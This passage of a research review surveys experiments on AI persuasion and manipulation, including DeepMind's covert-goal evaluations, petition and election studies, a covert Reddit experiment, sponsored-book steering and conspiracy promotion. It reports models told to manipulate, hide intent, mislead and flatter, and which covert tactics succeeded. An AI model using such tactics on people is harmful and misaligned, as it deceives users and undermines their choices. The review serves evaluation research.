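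The table gives the percentage of participants who did each thing, calculated from the study's counts. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the persuader's position moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone who opposed the position crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
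|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
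| Health: belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among people who read the finance cards, 99 strengthened their choice and 489 didn't, so the odds were 0.20. With the manipulative AI, 316 did and 328 didn't, so the odds were 0.96. The odds ratio is 0.96 divided by 0.20, or about 4.8, the largest in the study. The ratio was 1.52 for staking the bonus and 1.25 for donating to a campaign group, but the donation result was not statistically significant. In health, neither version of the AI had a significant effect on either action.

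The conversations therefore changed people's answers much more than they changed what people did with their bonuses. Part of the rise in petition signing may also result from the change in opinions. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, and only signatures on the persuader's side counted, so when more people were persuaded, more were shown a petition that counted.

Even the clearest result involving money doesn't show people acting against their own interest. A staked dollar became $2 if the strategy gained more than 5 percent, stayed at $1 if it roughly held its value, and fell to 50 cents if it lost more than 5 percent. On average the bet paid off unless a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise, so an honest adviser might well have recommended it.

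The team concluded that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The cards account for much of this ranking. The manipulative AI strengthened the beliefs of 59 percent of eligible participants in health and 49 percent in finance, but the health cards did almost as well as the AI, while the finance cards did badly. The researchers suggest that people may have found reviews from a focus group more appealing than analysts' opinions. With neutral cards, health might have ranked above policy.

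The model's safety training may also have lowered the health results. When the model had only a covert goal, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. The researchers think its training on medical topics may have made it stick too closely to its instructions. If so, someone who removed that training might get a stronger effect.

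### More manipulation without more success

Another language model searched the policy conversations for the eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had told the AI to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they had given the AI only a covert goal. Despite using the tactics more often, the AI told to manipulate did not do significantly better on any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit instructions to manipulate did help with some outcomes in finance and health, including raising the share of flipped beliefs in health from 41 to 55 percent.

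People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the AI disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make a useful tactic look counterproductive.

The percentages also make the counts of tactics look more certain than they are. The automatic judge was right 95 percent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set of difficult ones. Random mistakes in the counts would make any real link between tactics and success look weaker. Evaluators still can't count manipulative language instead of measuring its effect, because a model that rarely uses such language may be just as persuasive.

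India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in five of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and spend money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. However, these comparisons pool the people who talked to the AI with those who read cards. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but they don't show whether the AI had a larger effect on them.

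### Whether the model reached Google's threshold

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation for how the company tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation. Neither the summary nor the paper states whether Gemini 3 Pro or any later model reached the threshold in Google's safety framework. King refers readers to a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and cautions that behavior in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behavior elsewhere.

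The design suits the threshold in one respect, because a person in Google's comparison world without generative AI would read something like the cards. But the study's odds ratios alone can't be used to estimate severe harm. The effect on real savings could be negligible even with a ratio of 4.8 for allocating imaginary money. The non-significant ratio of 1.25 for donations could matter a great deal if it held for millions of people in an election campaign. Google therefore needs a further argument about how the measured outcomes relate to the severe ones, whichever verdict it reaches.

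### Signing petitions and changing minds

DeepMind's participants believed that their choices had consequences, but the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Compassion in World Farming. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, various current models spent about seven minutes trying to get each persuadee to sign. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates, and the researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

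Persuasion raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The models, the strategies and some of the petitions changed between the two, so the increase doesn't show that newer models were better. In the first experiment, participants in the persuasion group also gave the organisation an extra 8 pence of their bonus on average. When the researchers invited them to click a button up to 100 times to raise more money, they clicked only 2.3 more times than the control group. That difference was not statistically significant when the analysis excluded a petition about child poverty.

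Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed more minds also produced more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the usual formula gives wide 95 percent intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79. Sampling error in each estimated effect also biases the correlation towards zero. A moderate link between the two effects is therefore still possible.

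The instruction to supply facts about the issue, which had been the most effective prompt in the *Science* study of opinions, provides better evidence of a difference. It again ranked among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act had an effect of 21.2 points, and leading them from small agreements to an explicit pledge had an effect of 20.6. A model that could choose freely among all the strategies reached 23.7. How much people said they had learned predicted the change in their opinions, with correlations above 0.8 in both experiments, but did not predict whether they signed.

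The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it. So the models largely got sympathetic people to act on a view they already held. This could matter a great deal in an election, where turnout among supporters often decides the result, but it is not evidence that AI can persuade people to act against their interests or convictions.

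The finding means that a ranking of persuaders by their effect on opinions may not hold for their effect on actions. AI's lead over humans can extend to actions, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in the £1 donation contest with canvassers. But a new model that moves opinions no further than its predecessor may still be better at getting people to act, and a developer who relied on opinion sliders would miss the improvement.

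### What researchers may do to volunteers

Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment on people is "not defensible", citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics. They therefore used slight apparent harm as an indicator of more serious harm. A review board chaired by independent academics supervised their work. Such boards apply fairly standard rules, each of which limits what a persuasion experiment can measure.

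Participants must consent. Researchers may conceal part of a study's purpose if they reveal it afterwards, and DeepMind told people they were testing a new investment or health platform. In the petition experiments, the models were instructed to hide that they were trying to persuade. But all participants knew they were in a study and could leave. Requiring consent can make a persuader look stronger as well as weaker. People who distrust AI or dislike being influenced may never sign up, which would inflate the measured effect. Those who do take part may assume that no responsible researcher would let the AI hurt them, and follow advice they would question outside a study.

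Debriefing makes lasting effects hard to study. DeepMind debriefed participants with a video and a written explanation, then made them pass a comprehension quiz. Once people know that a supplement doesn't exist, researchers cannot find out whether they would still have been buying it a month later. If researchers wait a month to tell them, participants spend that month acting on a falsehood.

The stakes also have to be small. Savings of £30,000 are 10,000 times as large as a £3 bonus, and people may part more easily with money they received a few minutes ago than with money they earned over years. Larger payments would help, but a £300 bonus for each of 10,000 participants would cost £3 million, and the bonus would still be a windfall. Research ethics rule out taking participants' own money and keeping it.

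Researchers usually have to screen out people the experiment could seriously upset or endanger. Suppose a study excludes the 1 percent of the population who are in a mental health crisis, and one in ten of them would follow a chatbot's harmful advice. This group alone would produce a rate of 0.1 percent among all users, twice the upper limit that 6,000 conversations without such an event would suggest. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable people to future research, along with conversations about mental health, companionship and romance, in which a manipulative AI would probably have the most influence.

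The rule against lasting harm also limits what the persuader may do. DeepMind also had Gemini 3 Pro talk to simulated participants, so that it could instruct the model to behave more aggressively than was acceptable with people. When the model had manipulative instructions, 64.5 percent of its replies in those conversations contained at least one of the tactics, about twice the rate with real people. The researchers attribute the difference to how the simulated participants behaved, so it doesn't measure how much the ethical limits restrained the model. The simulations also can't show whether the extra manipulation would have worked on a person.

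King writes that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. These conversations would be more serious, but persuading someone to change a belief is still very different from persuading them to do something ruinous.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum on which OpenAI had based its persuasion test, told members that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on them without their consent. For about four months, AI-controlled accounts had answered people who asked for arguments against their own views. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.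 The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, the forum's mark for a changed view, according to The Decoder, a success rate of 7.7 percent. Telling whether the AI did better than human writers would require comparing this rate with that of human replies to similar posts, made equally early in the discussion, since a user may concede to whoever makes a good point first. Part of the success may also have come from the invented biographies, in which case the rate reflects the effect of lying as well as of argument.

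Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of old discussions instead of experimenting on people without their consent.

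A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, which comprised four studies (Ho, 2025). After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Then Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The findings have therefore not been through a journal's checks, and safety evaluators should give them little weight.

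Keeping the experiment secret solved only part of the measurement problem. The Reddit users didn't know they were in a test, so they had no reason to please a researcher or be on their guard. But they gave up nothing by awarding a delta, and people who post on that forum have already said they are open to changing their minds. The researchers broke a central rule of research ethics but learned nothing about whether AI can get people to act against their own interest.

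### Whether mild outcomes can stand in for severe ones

The most informative experiment would give a model months of access to ordinary people, including vulnerable ones, and let it try to make them do something disastrous, but nobody would be allowed to run it. A review board could approve a milder version only if it expected few participants to come to harm, so the more reason researchers have to think a model is dangerous, the less directly they can test it.

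Researchers can get closer to real stakes without hurting anyone by stopping an action at the last moment, as companies do when they send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. For example, a participant might agree to transfer real savings and then learn that the transfer was never going to happen. This still misleads people about something important, and many would be distressed to discover what they had been willing to do. Participants who know they are in a study might also guess that the transfer isn't real.

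Researchers could also test whether a model can persuade people to do something difficult that is good for them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying higher-stakes behavior such as vaccination and dieting. If a model got half of a group of smokers to quit after a week of conversations, that would be good evidence of exceptional influence over behavior. But many smokers already want to quit, and a model could be very good at helping people do what they want and much worse at getting them to do what they don't want. Success therefore wouldn't show that the model could persuade people to do harmful things. Failure wouldn't rule that out either, since a model that can't get people to overcome nicotine addiction might still be able to defraud them.

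Defenders of measuring mild outcomes can reply that scientists often estimate what they can't observe from what they can. Engineers, for example, can estimate the load that would break a bridge without destroying it. Persuasion researchers could measure effects on a series of increasingly serious actions and extrapolate the trend to severe cases.

A simple version of this is to assume that a persuader multiplies the odds of every action by the same number. Suppose one person in 10,000 would hand over their savings to a stranger without AI persuasion. With the odds ratio of 1.52 that DeepMind found for staking the bonus, the AI would add about 52 victims per million people. With the ratio of 4.76 for strengthened investment choices, it would add about 375. The estimates differ by a factor of seven, even though both ratios come from the same experiments with the same model.

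So the ratio is not constant even within DeepMind's finance experiments. The effect doesn't fall steadily with cost either, because asking to see an adviser, which cost nothing at that point, had a lower ratio (1.20) than staking money. In the petition study, the strategy that worked best on opinions worked worst on signatures, so an evaluator who chose a strategy based on opinions and then extrapolated to actions would start from the wrong one.

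Researchers have varied the stakes over only a narrow range. The first petition experiment randomly assigned bonuses of 50 pence, £1, £2 or £4. Persuasion raised donations by 4.9 percent of the bonus overall. For the two larger bonuses, it raised them by 12 pence, or about 4 percent of the £3 average. The effect therefore stayed fairly steady as a share of the bonus, which is mildly encouraging for extrapolation. But the largest bonus was only eight times the smallest, and somebody's life savings may be thousands of times larger than either.

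How much this matters depends on the harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If the worry is that AI will slightly shift millions of votes or donations, the experiments measure something close to the outcome of interest. They are much weaker evidence about rare, drastic acts, such as an employee handing over the passwords to a power grid. The problem is also a legal one, because the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and experimenters have to avoid causing such harm.

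Researchers could partly check the extrapolation by testing human persuaders whose real-world record is known. They might invite former con artists to join an ordinary ten-minute study with a £1 bonus, where they could do little damage. If people who had once talked victims out of their savings scored no higher than average, the test would be missing whatever made them dangerous. The canvassers' unremarkable results on policy suggest that this could happen. If the con artists scored much higher, researchers would have their first link between a mild outcome and a severe one, though only for persuaders who work the way human con artists do.

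## Whether participants can tell that they are being manipulated

Participants in a persuasion study often don't notice that they are being manipulated. Researchers can still make the main measurement, the persuader's effect, by comparing randomly assigned groups. Doctors can likewise measure how a drug changes blood pressure, even though patients can't feel the change.

Noticing also matters because if participants don't know what changed their minds, evaluators can't rely on their accounts of it. Opinion ratings on a slider don't show whether manipulation or honest argument changed someone's mind, and complaints won't show it either if manipulated people don't complain. Participants who don't notice the pressure also have no reason to use their right to leave the study.

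A participant who noticed the manipulation could also point out an effect that the survey didn't cover. If a chatbot that argues for road charges also makes people trust the mayor less, researchers who ask only about road charges will miss it. They can add questions, but each one is another chance of a false positive. With 200 outcomes and the usual 5 percent test, about ten will look significant by chance. A standard correction raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.66. In the hypothetical study of road charges, this raises the smallest significant effect from 2.2 points to 4.0.

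### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both how much participants were influenced and whether they noticed. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of five recent chatbots, which either only listed sponsored books first or also tried to persuade people to choose them. Some of the persuading chatbots came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and others had instructions to hide what they were doing.

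Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
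| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people without warning them, only 22.3 percent reported a bias. Those who did usually named the right books, so the hard part was noticing the bias at all. Persuasion changed the choice of at least 34 people in 100, compared with only listing sponsored books first. Even if everyone who noticed a bias was among those 34, about 12 people in 100 changed their choice without noticing, and the true number is probably much higher.

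The chatbots' methods help to explain this. They nearly always praised sponsored books glowingly, but the best predictors of success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Shoppers can recognise gushing praise much more easily than they can notice that the description of a book they haven't read lacks enthusiasm. But the chatbots chose their own methods, so these are only correlations.

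The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the study's standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. More surprisingly, detection accuracy reached only 35 percent even though the labels disclosed the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled advertising isn't bias, in which case their answers would understate what they knew.

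The choice of book mattered little to most participants. About two-thirds exchanged their book for one dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who care this little have no strong reason to watch for signs that they are being steered, and they might be more alert when buying a car or choosing a pension. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues take this small drop as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. It may also mean that people lost little by getting one decent novel instead of another.

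### False claims and the feeling of being lied to

A recommendation can mislead without containing a false statement, but even when claims were false, people in the 2026 contest between AI and human experts mostly didn't notice. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that an automated fact-checker judged inaccurate with persuadees' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in that feeling (0.05² = 0.0025). Mistakes by the fact-checker would weaken the correlation, but even if only half the variation in its scores reflected real differences in accuracy, the corrected figure would be only 0.05/√0.5, or about 0.07. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

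People might learn to distrust a persuader who keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where GPT-4.5 advised people on questions about science, logic and probability. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. When the advisor had been wrong four times in a row, 61 percent of students still switched to its answer on the fifth question, compared with 95 percent when it had always been right. The students had been very unsure about that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. Participants who got no feedback accepted a consistently wrong advisor's answer 48 percent of the time and a consistently right advisor's answer 38 percent of the time.

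The students who got feedback realised that the bad advisor was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the idea that it had made mistakes (5.7) almost as highly as the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Evaluators therefore can't use participants' suspicions to tell a deceptive model from an incompetent one.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which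 nobody had discussed, moved in the same direction, a side effect that researchers can detect only by asking about those theories too.

About 27 percent of the checkable claims the AI made in favour of the theories were false, compared with 12 percent of those it made against them. Participants still rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and they considered it no more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among those who had talked to the debunking AI. This may be because people had picked theories they found partly plausible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them. However, the difference in trust is small, and in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments the debunking AI received better ratings, which conflicts with the paper's discussion section. The safer conclusion is that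 the AI lost little goodwill by misleading people.

Once the researchers revealed the deception, its effect disappeared. A second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction came within minutes and addressed each false claim the participant had heard. Outside a study, a deceived person would have to suspect something and then find the right rebuttal.

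### Why ratings of persuasiveness mislead

People can't reliably tell which of two messages is more persuasive. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages and found that people's ratings of persuasiveness picked the message with the larger actual effect only 58 percent of the time. The margin of error is about 8 points, so this is not clearly better than chance. Yet campaign designers often assume that people can judge this, and OpenAI's Reddit test relied on evaluators' grades for persuasiveness.

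*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a well-known meta-analysis of 40 cases, seems to contradict this. It found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But that correlation is across individuals, and ranking persuaders requires a correlation across messages. Suppose three people read message A, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and move by 2, 6 and 10 points. Three others read message B, rate it 2, 4 and 6, and move by 4, 8 and 12. Across all six people, ratings and movement have a correlation of 0.83, yet B moved people further on average (8 points against 6) despite its lower average rating (4 against 5).

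Ratings may work better when one persuader is much stronger than another. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, both its persuasive effect and people's ratings of its arguments dropped. To find out whether a new model is somewhat more persuasive than the last one, an evaluator still has to measure how much people's views change.

### Arguing back less against a machine

People are much better at recognising an AI than at recognising manipulation. In an earlier experiment, about three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 knew they were facing a machine. This knowledge may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were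 talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many people said that a chatbot's position is fixed in advance. They therefore saw little point in contradicting it, and not objecting made them more open to its view. If he is right, contests in which persuadees aren't told whether their partner is a chatbot may understate how persuasive a chatbot is when people know it is one.

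Other results are less clear. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. If the labels appear on single messages, they are a poor test of Tomaino's explanation, because a reader can't argue with a single message. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less, so familiarity may offer some protection.

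Some effective techniques also don't feel like pressure. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than human persuaders did, gave practical help such as naming vegan brands, and was found more pleasant to talk to. A participant could easily remember all of this as friendliness and help.

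### How well people resist weak arguments

Some researchers think people are much less gullible than this evidence suggests, and that good arguments move them more than bad ones. The conspiracy experiments partly support this view. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of its debunking hardly changed. The drop was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations, but even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of what it had been. Debunking also produced more large changes of mind in the first experiment, moving 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for promotion.

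People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would publish it. Debunking lowered the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 points. Promotion raised that share by less than 9 points with all four models, although three of them had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

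Knowing the subject and hearing an opposing argument both seem to help people judge claims accurately. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments beat false ones only among people who were already very confident of their answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue against each other than after consulting a single AI advisor. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie".

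In a typical persuasion study, the participant talks to one persuader, often about an unfamiliar subject, and nobody answers the persuader's claims. Even a participant who caught every false claim could be misled, because the AI could select true facts and leave out their context. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. People's resistance to weak arguments gives them some protection against a clumsy persuader, but it doesn't limit what a persuader could achieve with arguments that look strong.

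### Answers given to please the researchers

Some of the measured effect may come from participants who give the answer they think the researchers want, a problem psychologists call "demand characteristics". The best direct evidence suggests that this is less common than one might fear. Mummolo and Peterson told participants the hypothesis in a 2019 study of more than 12,000 people, and *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that this did not change the treatment effects. But after a ten-minute conversation with a persistent and friendly partner, a person may also concede out of courtesy, regardless of what they think the researchers want.

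This objection mostly doesn't apply to the shopping study, because people who didn't realise that the chatbot was promoting certain books can't have chosen those books to please anyone. But politeness could also make participants reluctant to accuse a chatbot of bias, which would make detection rates look lower than they were.

Costello and colleagues argue that a wish to please would have affected both beliefs and social media posts, whereas promoting the theories had a large effect only on beliefs. This argument is reasonable for the conversations themselves but weaker for the correction afterwards. The researchers had just told participants that the AI had misled them, so participants knew which answer was sensible to give, and some of the 19.2-point drop may be compliance.

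In the expert contest, 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect on policy views remained five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues think inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain this. They are probably right about those 1.9 points, but the other 11 could have been real persuasion that wore off or politeness that ended with the session, and the follow-up can't distinguish between the two.

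Politeness could also hide how exceptional a persuader is. Suppose a model scores 9 points and human persuaders score 6, and 3 points of each score come from politeness. The model then appears to be one and a half times as persuasive as the humans, when it is twice as persuasive (6 points against 3). Researchers could estimate the size of the problem by telling a random half of the participants that the research team expects the conversation to have no effect. If scores were lower in that half, some of the answers must depend on what people think the researchers expect.

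### Whether a better persuader would be harder to notice

A more capable model might be better at guessing what a person would find suspicious, and so persuade them without raising alarm. The shopping study provides little sign of this so far. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and detection accuracy by 14.3 points, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, the increases were 13.8 and 5.9 points, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The ratios are similar, so the chatbots apparently became harder to notice by persuading less rather than by persuading more skilfully.

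Stronger persuasion could even be easier to notice, since a person whose opinion has jumped by 40 points may wonder why. And if a model persuades with sound evidence, participants who report no manipulation are correct. Researchers who want to study whether people notice manipulation therefore need to know which conversations contained it. They could, for example, assign it at random.

They could then give successive models the same instructions and record both the persuasive effect and how well people distinguish steered conversations from ordinary ones. The second measure has to allow for people who suspect everything. A standard way to do this is

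d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of people in steered conversations who report steering, and F is the share who report it in ordinary ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If people can't tell the difference, d′ is 0. If half of those in steered conversations and 16 percent of those in ordinary ones report steering, d′ is 1.

In the shopping study, the published figures imply that about 10 percent of people reported a bias when the chatbot listed sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them. This baseline is imperfect because even that chatbot favoured the sponsored books. Relative to this baseline, d′ was about 0.5 for the persuading chatbot and 0.25 for the one that hid its intent. If a later model kept the full 34-point effect while d′ fell to 0.25, that would be evidence of greater stealth.

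But d′ can't fall much further, so a model slightly stealthier than today's and one vastly stealthier would both score close to 0, just as very strong persuaders all score near the top of a slider. Researchers could tell such models apart better by making detection easier. They could pay participants for correct answers, teach them the common tactics beforehand or give them the transcript to reread. They could also ask trained reviewers to pick out the steered conversations without seeing the model's instructions. If a model still had a large effect on people while warned participants and trained reviewers did no better than chance, that would be strong evidence that nobody can detect its manipulation.

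## Longer and repeated exposure

Most of the conversations described so far lasted less than 15 minutes, but someone who likes a chatbot may talk to it every day for months. A short test could misjudge such a chatbot's influence because the effect of one conversation may wear off before it matters, the effects of many may add up, and people may accept from a familiar companion what they would reject from a stranger. Researchers have fairly good evidence on how fast effects wear off, but much less on the other two possibilities.

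### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the persuadees from their contest between AI and expert humans. In the three policy studies, 2,782 people, about 69 percent of the original persuadees, rated the same policies 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The 95 percent interval for the AI was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some of its effect probably lasted. The interval for the humans, −1.1 to 1.9, included zero.

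The AI's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI kept about 15 percent of its effect and the humans about 5 percent, but these shares are too uncertain to show that persuasion by AI lasts longer. Hackenburg and colleagues also saw no sign that it fades faster. They had reason to expect that it would, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner. Unlike the original studies, the follow-up had no analysis plan published in advance, but people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

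In the fundraising study, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of it remained. But the charity still had the money donated on the first day. A persuader who wants a single donation, bank transfer or vote needs the effect to last only until the person acts, and can time the conversation accordingly.

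Effects also shrink quickly at first. In the *Science* study of conversational persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If people kept losing the same share every month, less than 2 percent would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. In the contest, about 15 percent remained, and even the bottom of the interval corresponds to 3 percent. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that most of a shift in opinion disappears within weeks, while a small remainder fades very slowly or not at all.

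Researchers don't always mean the same thing by a lasting effect. The evidence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes from 47 people, with an average age of under 23, who returned after 14 to 16 days. That is long enough to show that a change didn't disappear overnight, but not long enough to show whether it would last a month.

### Voters in three countries

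In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether short conversations could change people's choice of candidate, which people usually care about more than the details of a benefit rule. For the American experiment, they recruited 2,306 citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

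Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. More than 1,500 Canadians took part in a similar experiment in the week before Canada's April 2025 election, and the effect was nearly three times as large. More than 2,100 Poles took part before their May 2025 presidential election. The team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and the effects reached double digits. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and probably knew much less about the ballot measure, so the chatbot could give them more new information about it.

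The team also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking to an AI that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
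| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures are larger than they would be in a study with a neutral control condition, because they compare two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot became only 5.0 points more likely to choose him, compared with their earlier answers.

The study also had a ceiling problem, because at least half of the Trump supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100 percent. The two chatbots' effects on the stated chance of voting differed by only 0.8 points among these people, but by 4.0 points among Trump supporters who started below 100 percent. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern among Harris supporters, with differences of 0.5 and 5.2 points. The averages for all supporters, about 2 points, therefore understate how far the chatbots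 could move people who started below 100 percent.

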